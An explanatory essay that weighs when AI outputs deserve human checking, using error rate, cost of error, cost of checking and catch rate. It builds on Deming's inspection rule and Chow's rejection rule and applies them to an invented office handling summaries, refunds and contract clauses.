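# Deciding which AI tasks need human verification: the cost of checking and the cost of error

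## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Human verification of AI output means that a person (the reviewer) examines an AI system's output, such as a summary, a piece of code or a ruling on a customer's claim, to find out whether it is right. AI systems produce output much faster than people can read it carefully, so an organisation that uses them must decide, for each kind of output, whether to check every item, check only a sample, or release the items unchecked. The choice depends on the cost of checking and the cost of error. A check always takes time, but it is useful only if the output is wrong, the error would have done harm, and the reviewer notices it.

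Software development has the best records of what happens when work is produced faster than people can review it, because its tools log who reviewed each change. Developers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague traditionally reads before they are added to the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which human reviewers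 left a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the median reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests a month without comment.

The company was not necessarily wrong to review less. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of follow-up fixes both stayed flat, although He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer look at.

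Some people want a single rule for all AI output. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who want humans accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its AI agents that code "must not" be reviewed by humans. Office work tends towards the opposite rule. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), organisations require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews AI output and has the authority to overturn it, for legal and reputational reasons. Catalini and co-authors, whose work MIT Sloan reports, count verification as a core part of how firms create value from AI. Neither rule distinguishes between outputs, although a missing clause in a contract justifies more checking than a typo in the notes of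 a routine meeting.

### Kinds of check

People use the word "check" for activities with different purposes. In a check before use, a reviewer examines each output early enough to stop it. This prevents harm directly, but it delays every output and takes the reviewer's time even when the output is correct.

An audit after use is a careful check of a sample of outputs to estimate the error rate of the whole set. For example, an office that audits fifty of last month's summaries has some idea of how much checking next month's summaries need. The audit comes too late to prevent most of the harm from errors in the sample, and it doesn't correct errors outside it.

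An automated test is code that runs on every output. Most of the effort goes into writing it, and it finds only the faults its author thought of. mySociety's *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool* (2026) gives an example. The civic-technology organisation wanted membership lists for British parliamentary groups, which were scattered over dozens of websites. It first planned to recruit volunteers because it feared that a language model would invent lists of MPs. Instead, it used a model to extract the names and wrote code to confirm that each one appears on the relevant site. This test catches invented members with very little effort, but it would let through an MP whom the page mentions only as a guest speaker.

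Review by a second AI model, which spread quickly at the company that He and colleagues studied, is harder to classify. Like a test, it runs on every output, but it can misjudge an output in ways nobody has listed beforehand. An organisation can also combine methods, for example by testing every output, sending some kinds to a reviewer and occasionally auditing the rest. Routing means sending each output either to a reviewer or straight into use.

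### The four quantities

The error rate, *p*, is the probability that an AI output of a given kind is wrong in a way its user would want corrected. Much bad output contains no false statement. *Problem Patterns in AI* (Leon Furze, 2026) sorts the recurring faults of generative AI under seven headings: truth, faithfulness, reasoning, judgement, knowledge, communication and aesthetics. A meeting summary that overstates how firmly the group agreed fails on faithfulness, even if every name and date in it is correct. One that pads three points into three paragraphs fails on communication, and whether that counts as an error depends on who has to read it. Two offices can therefore correctly report different error rates for the same summaries from the same AI system, so an office has to define what it counts as wrong before it measures *p*.

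The cost of error, *C*, is the harm done by an uncaught error minus the cost of fixing it if it had been caught. A caught error still has to be fixed, so checking saves only the difference. *C* depends heavily on where the error appears. Furze notes that an invented citation is trivial in a private brainstorm but catastrophic in a court filing.

The cost of checking, *k*, is the time, money and delay involved in examining one output, whether or not it turns out to be wrong. This cost is easy to underrate, and Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay that appeared on the Kansas Press Association's site. Feigh uses "verification burden" to mean the time and mental energy needed to determine whether an AI response is accurate and appropriate. Part of the burden is cognitive. Someone writing a document generally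 knows when it is done, but someone checking one has no clear point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it would take. Checking also takes time, because any error found has to be corrected and the result rechecked. Finally, it is harder to stay motivated when checking, because writing yields visible progress, while an hour of checking may only confirm that nothing was wrong.

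The burden Feigh describes includes more than *k*. It also includes correcting errors, which is needed only when the output was wrong and somebody noticed, so that work belongs in the subtraction inside *C*. Loss of motivation has a separate effect, because a bored reviewer may finish sooner, which makes the check seem like less work, but find fewer errors.

The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that a check finds. If a reviewer reads a hundred wrong outputs and spots seventy, *d* is 70%. The reviewer approves the other thirty, which become escaped errors, wrong outputs that somebody uses because no check caught them. They do the same harm as errors nobody looked for. Escaped errors may still be discovered later. Damien Charlotin keeps a catalogue of AI hallucinations (fabricated material, chiefly false citations) in legal cases, which had reached 1,809 entries when Furze wrote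 about it in August 2026. Opposing counsel or a judge usually caught the false citations after the filing had gone in. The catalogue can't be used to estimate *d* because it includes only errors that were discovered.

Ordinary users already weigh most of these quantities informally. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and asked in an open question whether they check AI output, and why. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said always, and 24% said rarely or never. The answers are self-reported and date from an earlier generation of models, but the reasons are informative. Some people checked because the work was going to a client, and some didn't bother because they used AI only for entertainment. Both reasons are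 judgements about *C*. Others estimated *p* from experience, because they had seen the AI invent references or had come to trust it after long use. One respondent had *k* in mind: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

The catch rate hardly comes up in these answers. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This rule works for errors that a reader would partly notice anyway, but, as Kelley and colleagues point out, someone who follows it will skip the check on an output whose errors are all hard to spot.

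### Charts with two axes

Most published advice reduces the decision to a chart with two axes. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook (2025) puts the cost of errors on the horizontal axis and the cost of validation on the vertical. Image generation goes at the bottom left, because mistakes rarely matter and people can judge a picture at a glance. Text-to-speech goes in the lower half, since someone has to listen to the audio, and how much its errors matter depends on what the audience expects. Code could go anywhere on the chart. An experienced programmer can readily find the faults in code he could have written himself, while a non-programmer who generates code for a safety-critical system is in the top right corner, where both costs are high. For tasks in that corner, Cook recommends reducing either the consequences of errors or the cost of validation.

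The chart's two axes are *C* and *k*. It is useful for a first sorting, but it omits the error rate. Cook remarks that everything has one, yet a tool that errs once in ten tries and a tool that errs once in a hundred thousand occupy the same point on the chart if they do the same job. The first may need a reader for every item and the second may need none, since a check is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds *k*/(*d* × *C*). The chart also omits the catch rate, *d*, so a validation that finds every error looks the same as one that finds half. Cook's account of AI errors suggests that this omission could matter a lot, because AI output is plausible by construction. A model that gets the capital of Illinois wrong might answer Chicago but would not answer Seattle, and a plausible error may be easier to miss.

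In *Cost versus Catchability in AI Use* (2026), Furze keeps the cost of error as one axis but replaces Cook's other axis with "catchability", the likelihood that someone will notice and correct a problem before it influences a decision, a communication or an action. This accounts for the possibility that a review fails, which Cook's chart omits. But catchability combines several things that an organisation would have to fix in different ways. To estimate it, Furze asks whether the reviewer knows the field and the client and has authoritative sources to hand, which affects *d*. He also asks whether anyone has set aside time for the review, whether a checklist forces it, and whether incentives reward scrutiny or speed. These largely affect whether a proper check takes place at all. Furze adds that problems become harder to catch as models improve, which concerns the output and would hold for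 any reviewer.

Furze's best example shows the mixture. A commercial solicitor who must compare every clause with the firm's precedent will very probably notice that a contract lacks a clause limiting liability, while a small-business owner who got the contract from a chatbot almost certainly won't. The solicitor has more expertise, a reference document and a compulsory procedure, so we can't tell from the example which of these explains the difference. Furze says the owner went to the chatbot because lawyers are expensive, and that expense is *k*, which isn't on the chart. The chart also omits how often chatbots leave the clause out.

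The chart from mySociety compares the cost of producing something without AI with the cost of verifying it. In the chart, AI is the better choice when the production cost is high and the verification cost is low, as with much code, and a human author is better in the reverse case. This helps with the earlier decision of whether to use AI for a task. Once the draft exists, the cost of writing it by hand doesn't affect whether someone should read it.

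Engineers have long used a method that includes three of the four quantities. In failure mode and effects analysis, for which the US military set out procedures in 1949, a team lists the ways a part or process can fail. In a common version, the team rates each failure for its severity, its probability and its chance of going undetected, then multiplies the ratings into a single risk number. The team can use this number to rank the failures, but not to decide whether a given inspection is worth making, because it leaves out the cost of the inspection.

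| Scheme | Error rate (*p*) | Cost of error (*C*) | Cost of checking (*k*) | Catch rate (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | no | yes | yes | no |
| Furze | no | yes | no | merged with whether anyone checks |
| mySociety | no | no | yes | no |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | yes | yes | no | yes |

### A running example

As an example, an imaginary office has an AI system that produces a thousand items a week, of three kinds. All the figures are invented. Costs are in minutes of staff time, with any money lost converted into the working time it would pay for.

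| Output | Number per week | Error rate (*p*) | Cost of checking one (*k*) | Cost of one error (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 600 | 5% | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Refund decisions | 300 | 4% | 3 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Contract clauses | 100 | 2% | 30 minutes | 6,000 minutes |

The table has no column for the catch rate. An office seldom knows this rate, because calculating it requires knowing how many errors its reviewers missed.

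Checking everything would take 40 hours a week for the summaries, 15 for the refunds and 50 for the clauses. The total is 105 hours, more than two and a half people working full time. About 956 of the 1,000 items in the batch have nothing wrong with them. The other 44 are, on average, 30 summaries, 12 refund decisions and 2 clauses. A manager who wanted to catch the most errors might start with the summaries, one who feared the worst single error would start with the clauses, and one who wanted the quickest check would start with the refunds.

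## When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when, on average, it prevents more harm than it costs. Factories faced this choice long before AI, because some of the parts they buy are defective and inspecting them takes time. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming advised factories to inspect either every incoming part of a given kind or none, depending on the share that are defective.

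### The all-or-none rule

Deming writes *k₁* for the cost of inspecting one part, and *k₂* for the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a defective part. Inspecting every part costs the factory *k₁* per part, but avoids a cost of *k₂* for each defective one. The factory has to replace defective parts whether or not it inspects, so the cost of replacements doesn't affect the choice. If a share *p* of the parts is defective, inspection avoids an average cost of *p* × *k₂* per part, so it pays for itself when *p* is greater than *k₁*/*k₂*.

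Deming advised a television manufacturer that spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit it bought. Replacing a faulty circuit at the end of the line cost about $30, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were faulty. The actual rate was only one or two in ten thousand, or about 0.015%. Testing therefore cost the company a net 29.6 cents per circuit, or almost $18 on a set with 60 circuits, which was nearly a tenth of what the set cost to make.

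If every part is equally likely to be defective, the cheapest policy is to inspect either all of them or none. Inspecting a fraction *f* of the parts costs *f* × *k₁* + (1 − *f*) × *p* × *k₂* per part, where *k₁* is the cost of inspecting a part, *p* is the share of parts that are defective, and *k₂* is the cost of letting a defective part through. This cost is linear in *f*, so it is lowest at *f* = 0 or *f* = 1. Deming gives the example of an assembly that cost $24 to test and $780 to replace if found defective at final inspection. The break-even defect rate was 3.1% and the actual rate was 2%, so the buyer should have tested none. Following the US military's standard sampling plan would have doubled the total cost.

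*Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) includes an exercise that lets readers try the rule with a pack of cards. Fifteen cards stand for parts, and clubs count as defective, so the average defect rate is 25%. If inspection costs $1 and repair costs $10, the break-even rate is 10%. Inspecting everything then costs about $20 on average, compared with about $42 for inspecting nothing. If inspection costs $2 and repair costs $5, the break-even rate rises to 40%. Inspecting nothing is then cheaper, at a little under $29, compared with about $40 for inspecting everything.

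Deming assumes that the factory considers one kind of part at a time, has replacements to hand, and tests every finished product before shipping it. He also assumes that a product fails this test exactly when the part is defective. Offices that use AI seldom have a comparable final test. When the television company stops testing circuits, it still finds the faulty ones at the end of the line, so *k₂* is the cost of a repair. Nobody tests a meeting summary after it has gone out, so the cost of an error includes any harm to the people who rely on the summary.

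### Allowing for reviewers who miss errors

The calculation above also assumes perfect inspection. To drop that assumption, we can write *C* as *H* − *r*, where *H* is the harm done by a missed error and *r* is the cost of fixing a caught one.

Without a check, the output is wrong with probability *p* and does harm *H*, so the expected cost is *p* × *H*. With a check, the office always pays *k*. With probability *p* × *d*, the output is wrong and the reviewer catches it, which costs *r*. With probability *p* × (1 − *d*), the output is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which costs *H*. The expected cost with a check is therefore *k* + *p* × *d* × *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Subtracting this from *p* × *H* gives the average gain from checking:

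*p* × *d* × (*H* − *r*) − *k* = *p* × *d* × *C* − *k*

The check pays for itself when *p* × *d* × *C* is greater than *k*. Dividing both sides by *d* × *C* gives the break-even error rate, *k*/(*d* × *C*). The factory rule is the special case where *d* is 100%.

Whether a check pays for itself can depend on its catch rate, as one of Deming's examples shows. William Latzko, of the Irving Trust Company in New York, supplied figures for clerical work in a bank or department store. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. The break-even error rate is one in 2,000, so Deming recommends checking every transaction. He notes that a checker may find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best, but leaves this out of the calculation. If the checker finds half, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000, and the check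 only just covers its cost at the lowest error rate in Latzko's figures. To catch more errors, Deming recommends having two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare their results.

### The rule applied to a thousand items

The table below applies the rule to the imaginary office, once with a perfect reviewer and once with one who catches 60% of errors. The gains are in staff hours per week, after subtracting the time spent checking.

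| Output | Error rate | Break-even rate (*d* = 100%) | Gain from checking all | Break-even rate (*d* = 60%) | Gain from checking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 5% | 20% | −30 hours | 33% | −34 hours |
| Refund decisions | 4% | 1.5% | 25 hours | 2.5% | 9 hours |
| Contract clauses | 2% | 0.5% | 150 hours | 0.83% | 70 hours |

The summaries are the only items that should go out unchecked, even though they have the highest error rate and contain most of the week's errors. Reading them all takes 40 hours and would prevent only 10 hours of harm even if the reviewer caught every error. An error in a summary would have to cause at least 80 minutes of harm, rather than 20, to justify the check.

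For the refunds and clauses, the decision is the same at both catch rates. Checking refunds saves more time than it takes if the reviewer catches more than 37.5% of the errors, and for clauses the threshold is 25%. The office can decide to check both with only a rough estimate of *d*, but it needs a better one to know how much harm remains. At a catch rate of 60%, the faulty clauses the reviewer misses still cause an average loss of 80 hours a week, more than the 50 hours spent reviewing clauses.

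### Deciding case by case

So far we have assumed that every item of a given kind has the same error rate. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for classifiers (programs that assign each case to a category) that can tell easy cases from hard ones. The rule allows a classifier to decline to answer.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states Chow's rule formally. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs *c*, which is less than one half. The classifier should decline whenever the probability that its most likely answer is wrong is at least *c*. The break-even formula gives the same threshold if declining means handing the case to a perfect reviewer, because then *k* = *c*, *C* = 1 and *d* = 1, so *k*/(*d* × *C*) = *c*. Chow's rule applies the factory's comparison to each case separately,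 using that case's probability of error.

If the question has two possible answers and *c* is 0.2, the classifier should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and otherwise decline to answer. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, this doesn't require the exact probability. The classifier should answer "yes" whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Likewise, an office needs to know only whether an output's error rate is above or below the break-even rate.

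Checking some of the outputs in a group can be worthwhile even when checking all of them isn't. Suppose a tenth of the office's summaries come from meetings with bad sound and 30% of those contain errors, compared with about 2% of the rest. The average error rate is still 5%. A perfect reviewer who reads only the 60 summaries from meetings with bad sound saves two hours a week, whereas reading all 600 loses 30 hours. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the break-even error rate is 33%, and even those 60 summaries aren't worth checking. Choosing what to check in this way requires a usable sign of which outputs are likely to be wrong.

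### When some mistakes cost more than others

Chow's rule, as stated above, treats every wrong answer as equally bad. In practice, a miss (failing to report a problem that exists) often does more harm than a false alarm. Because a wrong "no problem" is always a miss and a wrong "problem" is always a false alarm, each answer has its own break-even rate.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) calculates when expert review is worth its cost for a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. In its illustrative scenario, a review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of safe water is worth reviewing when its probability of error is above 1%, and a prediction of warm water only when that probability is above 33%.

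The benefit of review depended on the cost of a miss. When a miss cost 5 units, the reviewing policy that Yu and colleagues designed was slightly more expensive than leaving everything to the model. It was 19% cheaper when a miss cost 10, and 78% cheaper when a miss cost 100. But most of the 78% saving was possible without a reviewer. A fully automatic policy that adjusted the model's cut-off to reflect the unequal costs cost 0.596 units a day, compared with 0.567 for the policy with reviews. Chow's rule, using the model's own confidence, did better than either, at 0.416. An office with unequal costs should therefore consider making the AI system answer more cautiously, as well as adding reviewers.

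The refund decisions could be split in the same way, since the 200 minutes in the example is an average. Suppose half the decisions are approvals, where an error loses the office 50 minutes, and half are refusals, where an error loses it 350 because a customer wrongly refused may complain or leave. With a perfect reviewer, the break-even error rate is 6% for approvals and just under 0.9% for refusals. If both have an error rate of 4%, the office should check the refusals and leave the approvals unchecked. This halves the time spent on refund reviews and raises the weekly gain from 25 hours to 27.5.

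### When reviewers spoil correct outputs

Reviewers sometimes change a right answer into a wrong one, and factory inspection can also damage the parts being inspected. Deming reports that visual inspection and the handling that prepared for it ruined about 1% of the aluminium blanks at a hard-disk plant. Each blank cost $2, so the damage cost an average of 2 cents per blank, compared with 7 cents for the inspection itself.

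Let *s* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, and *S* the cost of each spoiled output. Correct outputs make up 1 − *p* of the total, so the check now pays when

*p* × *d* × *C* − (1 − *p*) × *s* × *S* > *k*

and the break-even error rate rises to (*k* + *s* × *S*)/(*d* × *C* + *s* × *S*). Even a small *s* can matter, because most of what a reviewer sees is correct. Suppose the refund reviewer catches 60% of errors but also reverses 1% of the correct decisions, at a cost of 200 minutes each. Per decision, the review prevents 4.8 minutes of harm, causes 1.9 minutes of new harm and takes 3 minutes to do. It no longer pays. For the clauses, if a spoiled clause costs 6,000 minutes, a reviewer with the same catch rate can spoil only about 0.7% of the correct ones before the check starts to lose money.

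The condition is simpler when the reviewer answers a yes-or-no question from scratch. If the reviewer is right with probability *a*, whatever the AI system answered, then *d* is *a* and *s* is 1 − *a*. Leaving aside the cost of review, if all mistakes cost the same, review helps only if *a* is greater than 1 − *p*. This means the reviewer has to be right more often than the AI system on the cases the reviewer sees.

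Yu and colleagues tested this with simulated reviewers. Their model was right on about 93% of the days their policy sent for review. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the accuracy of the final decisions from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The simulation spread the reviewers' mistakes at random. Real reviewers may well make more mistakes on cases where the model is also more likely to be wrong, and their average accuracy would then overstate how much they help.

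### Is the error rate known and stable?

An error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. The river model was wrong on about 7% of days at the station where Yu and colleagues developed it. At ten other stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. An office that left the model's answers unchecked because of its record at the first station would have made a bad mistake at any of the other ten.

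Deming warns against choosing "no inspection" when the defect rate is unknown. The buyer needs evidence either that the supplier's process is stable, meaning that defects vary only by chance around a constant average, or that even the worst batch will fall below the break-even rate. SPC for Excel advises continuing to inspect enough parts to know that the process hasn't changed. Emmanuel Papadakis makes the same point in *The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection* (1985), which examines manufacturing cases. Deming's rule saved money there, but several processes did not improve enough over a long period for the factory to stop inspecting everything.

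Statisticians have disagreed about whether sampling can help. Deming relies on Alexander Mood's 1943 theorem that, when a process is stable, the number of defects in a sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch. Using samples to decide which batches to inspect is then no better than tossing a coin. R. E. Barlow and X. Zhang published a critique of Deming's treatment of sampling in 1984. The main difficulty is that the theorem assumes the defect rate, *p*, is known. If *p* is unknown or drifting, a sample gives information about *p*, and therefore about the unchecked items.

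Suppose an update to the AI system has left the error rate for refunds at either 0.5% or 7.5%, and the office thinks these equally likely. The average is still 4%, above the break-even rate of 1.5%, so with a perfect reviewer the office would check every refund. If 50 checks then found no errors, the expected error rate would fall to about 0.7%, because that result is about 38 times as likely under the low rate as under the high one. The office could then stop checking.

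Deming accepts sampling when quality swings unpredictably, and he recommends rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 dissertation. The factory inspects everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the factory tests 200 items from each batch and inspects the rest only if it finds a defect. The office's summaries, where an error costs five times as much as a check, would still go unchecked. The refunds and clauses fall in the middle range, but there are only 100 clauses a week, so the sample would include them all.

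Sampling adds little assurance when errors are very rare. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a supplier with three defects in its last million parts. The next batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 of the parts and finding no defects raises that chance only to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% requires inspecting 760. Baudin would treat a single defect from such a supplier as strong evidence that the process had changed, and would inspect every part until the process recovered.

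### Errors that come together

Correlated errors change how much a check reveals, but not the average harm, provided that the harm from each error simply adds to the rest. Deming describes an example from the statistician I. D. Hill in which twenty machines make the same part. Nineteen are flawless and one makes only defects. If each batch contains equal numbers from every machine, exactly 5% of each batch is defective. Finding many defects in a sample therefore means that few are left in the rest of the batch, and the sensible course is to find the bad machine.

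AI errors may cluster in a similar way. If a system refuses every claim that involves a gift voucher, a reviewer who spots the pattern in one refusal can correct all the others. That check is worth more than *p* × *d* × *C*, which counts only the harm from the one item reviewed.

The error rate also has to be the rate for the item being checked. In an example from Deming, a car boot has 70 welded joints and one weld in 2,100 fails, so one boot in 30 leaks. If each of the office's contracts had 40 clauses written by AI, and each clause had an independent 2% chance of error, about 55% of the contracts would contain at least one error. The cost of error would also have to be measured per contract, since two bad clauses in one contract may do no more harm than one.

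### Time and money

The rule also assumes that the office has time for every check that pays for itself. Checking all the refunds and clauses takes 65 hours a week, more than one full-time reviewer can do, and the break-even rates alone aren't enough to decide which checks to drop.

Finally, the rule requires all costs to be in the same unit. Baudin considers the formula sound but says the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Deming thinks nobody knows what it costs when a faulty television tube reaches a customer, and he refuses to use cost-benefit analysis to design products that could injure or kill someone. In less serious cases, a rough figure may be enough. With a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, checking the clauses is worthwhile as long as an error costs more than 2,500 minutes, so the office's estimate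 of 6,000 could be more than twice the true figure without changing the decision. The margin is smaller for the refunds, where the estimate is 200 minutes and checking is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 125.

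## What an error costs

The imaginary office estimates the average loss from an error at 20 minutes for a meeting summary, 200 minutes for a refund decision and 6,000 minutes for a contract clause. Each figure for *C* combines several kinds of loss. An office that leaves out one kind can make the wrong decision about checking even if it knows its error rate exactly.

### The parts of the cost

Severity is the harm an error does to one person or one piece of work. The 200 minutes for refund decisions is the average of the 50 minutes the office loses by wrongly approving a refund and the 350 it loses by wrongly refusing one. Suppose every customer it wrongly refuses complains and eventually gets the money. The complaint takes 30 minutes of staff time, and one customer in ten then stops buying from the company. Each such loss is equivalent to 3,200 minutes, so the average loss from a wrong refusal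 is 30 + 320 = 350 minutes. The refund itself isn't part of *C*, because the office pays it whether or not a reviewer catches the error.

Reversibility is how much of the harm someone can undo. The office can pay a refund late, but it can't easily win back a customer who has left, and lost customers account for more than 90% of the 350 minutes. If a quick appeal and an apology halved the number who leave, the loss from a wrong refusal would fall from 350 minutes to 190 without anyone checking decisions in advance.

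An error costs more the longer it goes undiscovered, because people act on the wrong output in the meantime and a recurring fault affects more of them. If the AI system wrongly refuses ten gift-voucher claims a week, the fault affects ten customers if it lasts one week and 260 if it lasts six months.

The loss from an error also depends on whose losses are counted. The 350 minutes include only the office's. If each wrongly refused customer also spends two hours disputing the decision, the total is 470 minutes, and the break-even error rate for refusals, assuming a perfect reviewer, falls from 0.86% to 0.64%. For wrongly approved refunds, counting the customer lowers the net loss, because the customer gains most of what the office loses.

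### The cost depends on the use

*C* can change while the text stays the same. Suppose an AI system invents a statistic in some notes for a brainstorm. If the team drops the idea, the false number does no harm. But someone may paste the notes into a draft, a manager may forward the draft to the board, and the company may publish it as a report that investors rely on. Furze observes that documents tend to move towards higher-stakes uses like this, and that nobody turns a board report back into a private brainstorm. His conclusion that the cost of an error always increases over time is too strong, since a mistake in a sales forecast can do little harm once the quarter is over. Still, an office that decided how much to check a document based on its first use would often check too little.

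How much an error matters depends on how the document is used, even within a single category such as "AI-written notes". One sensible time to check a document is therefore when it is put to a new use. If one draft in twenty becomes a published report, checking only at publication takes a twentieth as many checks as checking every draft. But an error found that late may already have shaped the report's argument, which makes it harder to fix.

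### Invented citations in court

Legal work shows how the cost grows as an error moves from one use to the next. Suppose a chatbot invents a court decision that supports a lawyer's argument.

| Where the invented decision appears | What it takes to undo | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's notes | Deleting a line | The lawyer |
| A brief filed with the court | Correcting the brief and answering to the judge | The lawyer, the client, the opponent and the court |
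| A judge's order | An appeal and a new decision | Both sides and two courts |

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists an early example from June 2023, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer relied on ten decisions that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 the database held about 712 decisions from around the world, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a legal software company, reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These counts don't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain inventions, because nobody knows how many such filings there are, and both the use of AI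 and the scrutiny of citations have probably grown.

Most of the penalties are small. Of the 50 newest decisions that Charlotin had listed in early May 2026, ten carry a monetary penalty, and the largest is $17,200. The database records no fine in the 28 decisions that concern people without a lawyer. The average across all 50 is a little over $800, although some of the courts had not yet decided what to do.

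Some penalties are much larger. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Adding that case to the 50 would more than double their average. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case.

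Both payments compensate other people for their work, so they give some idea of what errors cost people outside the lawyer's office. Clients can lose too. The May entries include briefs that judges struck out and arguments that a court in Iowa treated as abandoned because no real authority supported them. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order and sent the case back, and a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent decisions.

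Looking up a citation costs much less than a penalty. Suppose a lookup takes $25 of a lawyer's time and always exposes a fake. If every fake led to a $1,000 penalty, looking up citations would pay for itself when more than 2.5% of them were invented. With a $55,000 penalty, the threshold would be about one in 2,200. Both calculations leave out fakes that nobody notices, which cost the lawyer nothing but may still mislead a judge.

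### One fault in many outputs

An AI system can make the same mistake in every output until someone changes the system, whereas people's mistakes vary from day to day. The system's bad weeks are therefore much worse than theirs, even if the average loss is the same.

The office produces 600 summaries a week, and 5% of them contain an error that wastes 20 minutes. If the errors are independent of one another, almost every week has between 20 and 40 of them. If the system instead works perfectly for nineteen weeks out of twenty, and a faulty update spoils all 600 summaries in the other week, the average is still 30 errors and 10 wasted hours a week, but all 200 hours are wasted in a single week.

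A tail measure describes the bad outcomes separately from the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of weeks. The last row of the table assumes a perfect reviewer who reads every summary. All the rows leave out the cost of fixing the errors the reviewer finds.

| | Average per week | Average in the worst 5% of weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No check, independent errors | 10 hours | about 14 hours |
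| No check, one faulty week in twenty | 10 hours | 200 hours |
| Checking every summary | 40 hours | 40 hours |

If only the average loss matters, the summaries should go out unchecked in either case. But an office that could not cope with losing more than 100 hours in a week would have to guard against faulty updates. Checking every summary would do this, but it would take 30 hours a week more than it saves on average. A fault that spoils every summary is easier to find, because reading a handful at the start of each week would reveal it in a few minutes. If the fault spoiled only the summaries of meetings held in Welsh, the reviewer would find it only if the handful included one of those.

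The calculation also assumes that 600 errors do 600 times the harm of one. They may do more, because the office can handle a few complaints a day but not several hundred, or less, because the office can correct them all with one email.

### Rare disasters

A rare, very large loss can make up most of the average even if the office has never had one. Suppose 98% of faulty contract clauses take 1,000 minutes each to renegotiate, and the other 2% each lead to a lawsuit that takes 251,000 minutes, or about two years of one person's work. The average is still 6,000 minutes, but more than four-fifths of it comes from the lawsuits.

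Leaving clauses unchecked loses the office an average of 12,000 minutes a week, while checking them takes 3,000. But if the office stopped checking for ten weeks, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of the clauses from that period would ever lead to a lawsuit. A manager looking back would then see only two faulty clauses a week at 1,000 minutes each, and might conclude that checking was a waste of time. To estimate *C* for work like this, the office has to ask how large the loss would be in the worst plausible case and how likely that case is, using other firms' experience as well as its own. The court penalties are skewed in the same way, so a lawyer who knew only the median would think that invented citations carried no penalty.

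CVaR has the same difficulty, because it depends on rare cases, which have the least evidence. It also depends on the chosen percentage. For the summaries with one faulty week in twenty, the average loss is 200 hours in the worst 5% of weeks and 100 hours in the worst 10%. An organisation that could easily absorb the loss and faces many unrelated risks does best in the long run by following the average. A tail limit makes more sense for a small firm that a single lawsuit could close.

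*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding how much human oversight an AI agent needs. The user sets a minimum success rate, and the method looks for the cheapest oversight policy that reaches it, then tests that policy on new cases. Where the severity or concentration of failures matters, the user can also set a limit on a tail measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The success rate counts every failure equally, so without this limit a policy could meet its target while letting through the few errors that do most of the harm.

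### Harms without a price

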